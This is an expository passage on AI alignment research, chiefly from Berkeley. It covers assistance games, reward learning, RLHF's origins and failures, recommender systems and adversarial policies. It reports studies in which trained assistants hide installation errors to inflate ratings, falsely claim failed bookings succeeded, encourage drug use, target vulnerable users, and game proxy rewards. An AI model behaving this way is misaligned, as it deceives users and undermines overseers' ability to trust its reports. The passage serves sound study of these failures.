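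Fisac returned to the problem nine years later at Princeton, with Lazarski. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. Suppose the robot gives only a 20% chance to the shape she wants. Only one move makes sense for her goal, but someone who wanted the other shape might make it half the time. When she makes it, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises the robot's estimate to 33%, and the robot builds the wrong shape. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does can stop it. A pragmatic robot treats the same move as a signal of her goal and corrects itself at once. Lazarski and Fisac proved that for games of this kind, where each goal can be matched to its own action without prior agreement, looking one step ahead gives the best possible play. Critics had objected that pragmatic robots depend on the human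 teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what she does even when she isn't teaching, which gives her more control over it. They tested this only on the block-building game.

### Overcooked

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied the problem of modeling the human on its own. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for a shared reward. Both players know the goal, so it isn't an assistance game in the full sense, and the difficulty is predicting what the partner will do.

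At the time, the best game-playing programs trained against copies of themselves. This works in competitive games because an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In a small example by Carroll and colleagues, a program picks a move that scores 3 against a perfect opponent, and it scores 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the program picks a move that would score 8 if the human played perfectly, but the human errs and it scores 1.

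The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts and split the recordings in two. They used one half to train a program that imitates people, to serve as a practice partner, and the other half to train a second imitator, to stand in for a real person in the tests. Agents trained with copies of themselves did excellently with those copies, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to do even as well as the first imitator. The agent that had practiced with the first imitator did much better.

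The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the others on three layouts and roughly tied with the best of them on the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than both (p = .01 and p < .01). The effect was weaker than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the inflexible agents. On a ring-shaped layout, for example, agents trained with copies of themselves usually would go only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

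A bad human model can also hurt performance. On the two layouts where the imitator played worst, the agent trained with it lost its advantage. A planning program that relied on the imitator got stuck in loops when paired with the stand-in, though it did well when it could plan using the stand-in's exact behavior. Carroll and colleagues also couldn't rule out that training with any erratic partner would have helped as much, though they thought it unlikely.

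*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes the game as widely used for research on human-AI collaboration, and *CooT* (2025) uses it in a human study. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with several agents, and on the ring-shaped layout one agent beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) makes the game more like an assistance game by giving the partner a private preference. In one case, the human wants tomato soup and picks up only tomatoes, but an agent trained with many different partners ignores this and ruins the soup by adding onions.

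### From two players to one

Carroll and colleagues had treated the imitator as part of the environment, which turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. In 2020 Rohin Shah and others, including Russell, generalized this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Once the human's behavior is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process, so a designer can use ordinary planning and reinforcement learning.

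They argue that assistance is better because one policy both learns and acts. In the example of the robot vacuum cleaner and the jigsaw puzzle, a robot that learns its reward function first must finish learning before it cleans. An assistant can clean the kitchen while the owner is out, since the kitchen needs cleaning whatever she thinks about the puzzle, and leave the rug until she gets home. It asks only about what affects its next decision. The drawback is that the assistant is the best one for the designer's model of a human, and may not be the best one for the owner.

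### A house in Minecraft

Assistance games stayed tiny until Laidlaw and colleagues released AssistanceZero in April 2025. The whole team, including Russell and Dragan, was at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy's grant to the center paid for part of the work.

In the video game Minecraft, players build things out of blocks. In the researchers' version, a person and an assistant share a space with 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. There are over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are legal at any moment.

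They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated builder. Working alone, the builder took about 200 actions and finished 71% of the house. With the PPO assistant, it took 203 actions, and the assistant built nothing. The assistant's score depended on the builder's moves as well as its own, and most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

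AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what a move is worth, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. The network has four outputs:

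- which of the assistant's moves look promising
- how much reward is likely to follow from the current position
- what the person will do next
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house

The assistant chooses a move by running simulations. In each one, it tries a move, favoring those that look good or that it has rarely tried. It samples the person's reply from its predictions, works out the resulting state, and scores the exchange by averaging the reward over its guesses about the house. It then continues from that state. After many simulations, it prefers the moves it has tried most often. If the network gives an empty position a 70% chance of being stone in the finished house, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 50% the expected reward is zero, and the assistant may do better to wait and watch.

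The huge number of goals is manageable because the reward is a sum over positions, so the network needs only 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each position. Most human goals are harder to divide up this way.

With AssistanceZero, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the builder needed 158 actions instead of 200. Together they finished 80% of the house. The trained assistant did just as well with the simulations switched off, so the gain didn't come from extra computation during play. A version whose network had no memory of earlier moves didn't help the builder.

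### Which human to practice with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people. Two builders trained only to finish the house were much too fast, completing at least 96% of it in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Programs that imitated 18 recorded games by five people were too slow, completing about 40% in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. The best match was a hybrid that searches for good moves but stays close to what the imitator would do. It completed 75% in ten minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 80% and 95% for people.

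They used this hybrid to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained in more familiar ways. One worked like the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action, and acted when its confidence in a prediction was high. The other started from the same network and learned to copy an expert human assistant, as in the first stage of training a chatbot.

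| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copying an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The comparison leaves out RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF asks people to compare single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, which nobody can usefully rate. The expert-copying assistant also had only nine recorded games to copy, so its weak results are poor evidence about chatbots, whose makers have far more data.

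In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without being told which helper they had. The human expert was Micah Carroll, first author of the *Overcooked* study. On a five-point helpfulness scale, the expert-copying assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and Carroll 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). AssistanceZero showed several behaviors that nobody had programmed. For example, when a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

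This is good evidence that the approach works with real people in a game with a visible target, though the study was small, covered one game, and was run by the people who built the assistant.

### Assistants that talk

Laidlaw and colleagues left applying assistance games to language models for future work, but they outlined a method. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. A coding assistant could instead aim to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated person, which would give it a reason to look for bugs that person wouldn't notice.

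Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, wrote in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that assistance games had not yet been applied to modern agents built on large language models. They attribute this to the standard game's assumption that a person has one fixed goal from a known list. A real person shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only later that it can't contain dairy. In their version, the hidden parameter is a set of goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation. A language model proposes sets of goals, discards unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs, and the assistant acts on the sets that win most often. On shopping, household and coding tasks, this method did better than assistants that kept no explicit list of goals. It is an approximation,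 and they don't claim that it finds the best strategy.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied when an assistant should ask a question. They work in Singapore and Oxford, so the paper is also an example of assistance games being used outside Berkeley. Existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and replies in ordinary language, so their program, REVOIR, looks only a step or two ahead. It lists possible meanings of a request, simulates the answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user.

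Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two things a user means. A right answer is worth 1, and asking a question first reduces that by 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.6, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong guess for the same 0.1 reduction, guessing first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so it should guess. REVOIR made this switch from asking to guessing in tests on ambiguous questions. In a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason for longer. The users were again simulated, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one it faced.

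Other researchers train language models on setups that resemble assistance games. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a simulated user knows the intended meaning of a question, and the assistant has to help the user reach the right answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training with simulated users who hold back part of what they want, then an evaluation with people that also measured how much effort the questions required of them.

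Dragan has also worked on an alternative that doesn't infer goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), she and five others trained coding assistants to maximize the effect of the programmer's own next actions. In practice, such an assistant does the predictable parts and leaves the real choices to the programmer. They tested the method only on competitive programming problems. Shallow Review's overview of the area, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists the paper alongside AssistanceZero.

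### Why RLHF is still the standard

All of these are research prototypes tested on benchmarks or in small studies, and none is a deployed product. A frontier lab could be training models on such games without publishing the work, but RLHF and its variants remain the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant.

RLHF is much easier to scale, because it treats each answer as a complete problem. An assistance game needs a simulated person who responds sensibly to whatever the assistant does, over a whole conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues had to try eight models of the person for one building game. That game also had a fixed goal, a complete list of legal moves and a score that a program can compute, none of which a conversation provides.

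Supporters of assistance games reply that RLHF is easy partly because it leaves out the hard part. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that raters can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful answers, which encourages deception, and that judging one answer at a time discourages a model from asking what someone meant. In an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded only when the person's actual goal is met. They also think language models have made the missing parts easier to supply, since a model can now play the user, describe the goals and judge the result. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues continue the theoretical work in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which presents what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who play the same kind of game repeatedly.

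The argument about deception depends on the model that scores the assistant. An assistant that can't gain by fooling the user may still gain by fooling that model, unless a program can check whether the goal was met, for example by running tests. A simulated user is also only a model of a human. If real people ask for things differently, change their minds more often or tire of questions sooner, an assistant trained on simulated users can fail them as the *Overcooked* agents did.

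## Learning rewards from people and the ways it fails

Most AI systems first get a reward function, from a designer or from data about people, and then maximize it, rather than playing an assistance game. Much of the center's other research works within this two-step approach. The earlier papers try to learn more from the evidence people provide, and the later ones show how the learned reward goes wrong.

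### A written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. In the vacuum cleaner example, she probably pictured an empty floor when she wrote "one point per gram of dust", and she would have written the same rule whether or not she cared about jigsaw puzzles. So the rule is no evidence of whether she cares about them, but a robot that takes it literally treats the missing penalty as zero.

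Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that robots treat a written reward as an observation about the true one. They assumed that the better the behavior a function produces in the training environment, judged by the designer's true goals, the more likely she is to write it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior it produces in training).

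The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula and Bayes' rule to work backward from the function she wrote to the functions she might have meant.

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a garden. On the training map it can go straight over two squares of dirt and two of grass, or around over six squares of dirt. The designer sets a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, so the robot goes around, for a total of −6 instead of −8. The map has no lava, so she doesn't mention it, and the program gives it a value of 0.

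The robot starts by assigning equal probability to four combinations, in which the true penalty for grass is 3 or 1 and the true penalty for lava is 50 or 0. For simplicity, let β be 1 and let the designer choose between two rules, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. If the grass penalty is 3, going around is better by 2 points, and she writes the first rule 88% of the time. If it is 1, going across is better by 2 points, and she writes the first rule 12% of the time. When the robot is given the first rule, its probability that the grass penalty is 3 therefore rises to 88%. Its probabilities for lava stay at 50%, because the designer would write the first rule just as often whichever lava penalty was true.

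Now the robot meets a new map, where the short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses six squares of dirt. The written reward gives −3 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava. A robot that treats the reward as evidence values the short route at either −3 or −53, an average of −28, so it takes the long route.

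Uncertainty alone doesn't always protect the robot. If it had started with only a 5% chance that lava is harmful, the short route would average −5.5, and the robot would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible reward functions and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot's sensors could identify each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. Another version modeled reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. Two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on the test map one of them identified some lava squares as the target. The robot that used inverse reward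 design went to a target that both sensors identified.

The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava better than one that took the reward literally, but it did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The experiments also used simulated designers and reward functions that were simple weighted sums, and the robot had to solve a planning problem just to interpret the reward. Because it planned for the worst case, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asked the designer to choose between reward functions and did substantially better in new environments than with the original method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment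 and treats them all as evidence of the intended reward.

### Other behavior as evidence

Once a written reward counts as evidence, so can almost anything a person does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one formula. They model a person's behavior as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are more likely:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

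To use it, a designer has to specify what the options were and which robot behavior each one corresponds to.

| What the person does | Options she had | Robot behavior her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two runs | The two runs | The run she picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run she could have shown | The run she showed |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping and staying put |
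| Punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | The run she had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Every function she might have written | The runs it produces in training |

If the vacuum cleaner's owner switches it off just before it reaches the puzzle, the robot compares stopping with carrying on. With β at 1, she would press the switch 99% of the time if running over the puzzle lost her 5 points, and 12% of the time if it gained her 2. If the robot gave these two cases equal probability beforehand, one press raises the probability that she minds to 89%.

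The formula also lets a robot combine several kinds of feedback and choose which to ask for. In small experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later. They also pointed out that when people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence. Someone who reaches for the off switch when she could have nudged the robot probably thinks something is badly wrong.

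People also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah, Dragan and three others had a robot infer preferences from the state of a place where people already live. In an example that Jeon and colleagues give, a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet, and the carpet is spotless. If the two routes are equally quick and the owner has crossed ten times, the chance that the carpet would be untouched if she didn't mind walking on it is 1 in 1,024. A robot that initially gave even odds to her avoiding the carpet and not minding it would become 99.9% sure that she avoids it. The method adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state, so the result depends on what the robot assumes about that past. For example, a clean carpet isn't evidence that she avoids it if it arrived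 this morning.

This work gave researchers a common language more than a new technique. Jeon and colleagues warned that if the robot's model of people is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. The center's role is also less clear here, since Jeon was at Stanford and the acknowledgments thank Dragan's lab, Open Philanthropy, the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation.

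### What the evidence can't reveal

Even unlimited evidence may leave several reward functions possible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for each kind of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person. Russell was the only one of the five researchers who listed the center as his affiliation.

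Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a robot gains 3 points for entering the kitchen and loses 3 for leaving it, the points cancel on every round trip, and its best route stays the same. (When later rewards count for less, the points need a small adjustment for this to hold.) No demonstration can reveal these extra points, but a robot that only needs the best behavior in the same environment doesn't have to know about them.

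Comparisons are more informative if people make mistakes. Someone who never errs always prefers a run that saves the puzzle to one that breaks it, whether the puzzle is worth 3 points to her or 300. Her choices show how she ranks the outcomes but not how much more she values one than another, so the robot can't tell whether a cleaner rug is worth a 10% risk to the puzzle. If she errs more often when two runs are close in value, as the usual model assumes, the frequency of her errors shows how far apart the values are. This works only if her errors follow exactly that pattern, and Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely behave as such models predict.

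The ambiguity does harm when a robot learns in one place and works in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B, each half the time, and demonstrations establish that it is worth 2 points on average. The demonstrations fit a reward of 4 for A and 0 for B, or the reverse. If A happens 90% of the time in the robot's new environment, the action is worth 3.6 points under the first reward and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of data that includes demonstrations, the learned reward of an action can have any value wherever the new environment responds to that action differently. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as on the action.

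They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most kinds of feedback from a single environment leave similar gaps. Learning how people err along with what they want won't solve the problem, because behavior can't separate the two without further assumptions, as Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2018. For example, a detour made out of habit can always be explained as a preference. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) examines what to do when ambiguity remains, and cites both inverse reward design and reward-rational choice.

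### Where RLHF came from

The modern method of RLHF comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei posted in June 2017. It was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, and none of the six was on CHAI's faculty, though some online summaries wrongly credit the center with inventing RLHF. In the paper, people compared short video clips of an agent, and a neural network learned the reward from their choices. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

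Riad Akrour and colleagues had already worked on learning from comparisons by 2012, as had Alan Fern, whose later model of assistance came before Berkeley's. Dragan co-wrote two robotics papers, in 2016 and 2017, on how a robot should choose which pairs to show people. Dorsa Sadigh, whom CHAI counts among its alumni, co-wrote the second. In their survey of this literature, Jeon and colleagues credit Christiano's team with bringing deep neural networks into the field. Christiano's team cited Russell for his work with Ng on inverse reinforcement learning and for a magazine article about misaligned objectives, but both predate the center.

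OpenAI then applied the method to language models. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models to summarize text, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train models to follow instructions. Anthropic, which Amodei and Brown had helped found, published its own version of the method in April 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

The mistake is understandable. Christiano earned his doctorate at Berkeley, but in theoretical computer science. Abbeel was one of the center's professors while working at OpenAI in 2017. His former student John Schulman led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used. These are links to Berkeley more than to the center. Later theory may have added to the confusion. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of both reward-rational choice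 and assistance games. This is mathematically correct, but the general framework of reward-rational choice came three years after RLHF.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Sadigh and Carroll, all from the center, helped write a long 2023 review of the problems with RLHF. Stephen Casper of MIT led the review, which had more than 30 authors. Three later papers with Berkeley authors examined particular failures.

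### Raters who see only part of what happened

The usual theory of RLHF assumes that raters see everything the AI does. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when raters see only part of it, such as when an assistant works on a computer in the background and the rater reads only a log.

In the main example, an assistant has to install software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success earns 6 points, a visible failure loses 5, and a hidden failure loses 6 because it is harder to repair. The honest assistant averages 0.5 points, and the one that hides errors averages 0.

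The rater can't distinguish a hidden failure from a case where the assistant never tried to install the software, an outcome worth 0. If she thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time, she values an empty log at −0.6. To her, hiding errors is then worth 2.7 points on average and honesty 0.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. With these payoffs, honesty scores higher only if she thinks more than five in six empty logs are hidden failures.

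The researchers call this deceptive inflation: the AI gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate it. They call the opposite failure overjustification, in which the AI gives up something valuable to prove that it did well. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so an assistant with a suspicious rater prints a long log that she would rather not read. They proved that if what the rater sees is determined entirely by what happened, any policy RLHF settles on that isn't truly the best shows at least one of these failures.

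Lang and colleagues then asked whether the learning program could correct for what the rater misses. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior. A version given exactly what the rater believed when she saw each log found it in three, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the rater's choices fit more than one reward, so no amount of data would have been enough. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, if the choices would otherwise identify it. In practice, the hard part would be finding out what raters believe.

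The raters in these cases were simulated, but an experiment with people later in 2024 found a similar effect. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, trained language models with RLHF and gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems.

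The center can reasonably claim credit for the theory. Lang visited CHAI during part of the project, and all of the researchers thank Open Philanthropy for supporting it.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A learned reward can also fail when the raters see everything, because it is a proxy for the true goal and tends to be accurate only for the kind of behavior that people rated. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people normally drive. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a system optimizes such a proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

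One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence everyone else. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times as long as people drive normally. A program that maximized average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let cars on the highway speed up while others were stuck on the ramps.

This suggests that a system should improve the proxy without straying too far from the base policy. Ordinary RLHF already does this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the system's choices differ from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes. The first is to compare the situations the two policies reach instead of their individual choices, because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to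 save money, pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

The second change is to use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which punishes large departures much more heavily. If the system produces an answer 100 times as often as the original model did, that answer adds about 4.6 to the KL penalty and about 100 to the χ² penalty. The χ² version also comes with a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, then

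true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If the divergence is 9, the bound falls below zero and guarantees no improvement.

They compared the penalties in simulations, including one of RLHF. Higher numbers are better, and each is the median of five runs.

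| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Best χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model with RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

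Without a penalty, the failure is large in all four, and penalizing the situations reached clearly helps with blood sugar. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the situations reached did slightly better than any χ² penalty. For the language model, the two differ by 0.13, which is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, not people's judgments. The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't pick so easily, though χ² worked over a wider range of strengths. The acknowledgments don't mention the center. Open Philanthropy supported Laidlaw, who went on to lead the AssistanceZero project, through a personal fellowship.

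### Models trained to please their users

Companies can also train chatbots on their users' reactions, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. The 128,000 opening prompts covered 28 situations of four kinds: therapy-like chats, booking a ticket, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

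Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to say it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users gave higher ratings for support.

At first all of the simulated users rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made most users in the therapy chats sensible and left only 2% who rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognize the 2% and behave well with everyone else. A company that tested it on typical users would probably have missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

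Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The targeting result needs some caution because the vulnerable users may have been easier to recognize than real people. A language model wrote their descriptions, with instructions to imply that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also admit that these users' feedback wasn't typical of real users, but argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn to target them.

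In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The incident supports the basic warning of the 2024 experiment, though not its more extreme results.

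### Recommender systems

The center's main applied case is the programs that choose posts and videos, which have learned from users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have. Russell has argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more clicks by changing people than by serving them.

For example, suppose someone clicks on half of the football stories she sees and 30% of the angry political ones, but after seeing four political stories she clicks on 80% of the ones that follow. Over ten stories, football gets an average of 5 clicks and politics gets 4 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. A system that maximizes only the next click shows her football, while one that maximizes clicks over all ten stories shows her politics, which changes her tastes.

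In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed checking whether a recommender would manipulate users' preferences before it goes live. They trained a model on records of past behavior to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalized the recommender for causing changes outside a range that its designers consider safe, such as those that would happen without it. In simulations, this removed the manipulative behavior and still produced engagement. However, the researchers could look up the simulated users' preferences, which a company can't do with real users, and someone has to decide which changes are safe.

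Smitha Milli, with Carroll, Dragan and three others, tested this question in a randomized experiment on Twitter in 2023. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant with the most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Participants felt worse about that side after reading the political posts it chose, and they didn't prefer those posts. Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may have shown them fewer posts from the other side. The experiment is better evidence for part of Russell's claim than he gave in 2020. It shows that the algorithm amplified divisive posts, but it measured people's immediate reactions, not whether they became more extreme over the years.

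Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the center, set out to test alternatives through the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which invited teams to submit ranking algorithms in 2024. The winning algorithms were tested on volunteers using a browser extension that reordered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The extension works without the companies' cooperation and assigns people to rankings at random, so the experiment can measure effects on attitudes over months. The companies can ignore the results, and Russell has separately pressed governments for rules on recommender systems.

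## Adversarial policies, the Go result and FAR AI

In most of the failures described so far, a machine had the wrong objective or a wrong model of the person it served. Adam Gleave, one of Russell's doctoral students, studied machines that had the right objective, winning a game, and showed that an opponent could still make them lose in absurd ways. He began with simulated robots in 2019. In 2022 he and others beat the strongest public Go program, and by then he had started his own organization, FAR AI.

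### An opponent that falls over

Tiny changes to the pixels of a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. An attacker can rarely edit what a robot's sensors report, but she can act in the robot's surroundings, as a pedestrian does when she steps into the road in front of a self-driving car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker who can only act in the world, like any other player, could cause similar failures.

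They used two-player games between simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had built. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The robots had learned by self-play, here by practicing against older copies of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and his co-authors froze one robot, the victim, so that it stopped learning. As in the *Overcooked* study, this turned the game into an ordinary single-player problem. The opponent's only rewards were a positive one for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

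The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one. Instead of standing up, it dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed reading, so it couldn't see what the opponent was doing. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but it won 99% against the opponent on the ground. The attack therefore worked through what the runner saw. Seeing this opponent cut the runner's win rate from 99% to 14%, whereas in the off-switch game free information can't hurt a sensible decision maker. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner.

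The results were weaker in simulated sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of rounds while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of rounds, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attacker also did poorly against four-legged robots. The researchers suspected that an attack works better when the attacker controls more of what the victim sees, because the victim sees 24 numbers describing a human-shaped opponent's joints and 15 describing a four-legged one's, but a comparison of two body shapes is weak evidence for this.

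Training the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a runner trained only this way lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Repeating the attack produced a new opponent that won at least as often as the first, by lying down and tripping the runner. The researchers found the change of tactics encouraging because confusing the runner no longer worked.

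These results were easy to dismiss, because the robots were worse than people at these games and perhaps weren't good enough yet.

### Beating KataGo

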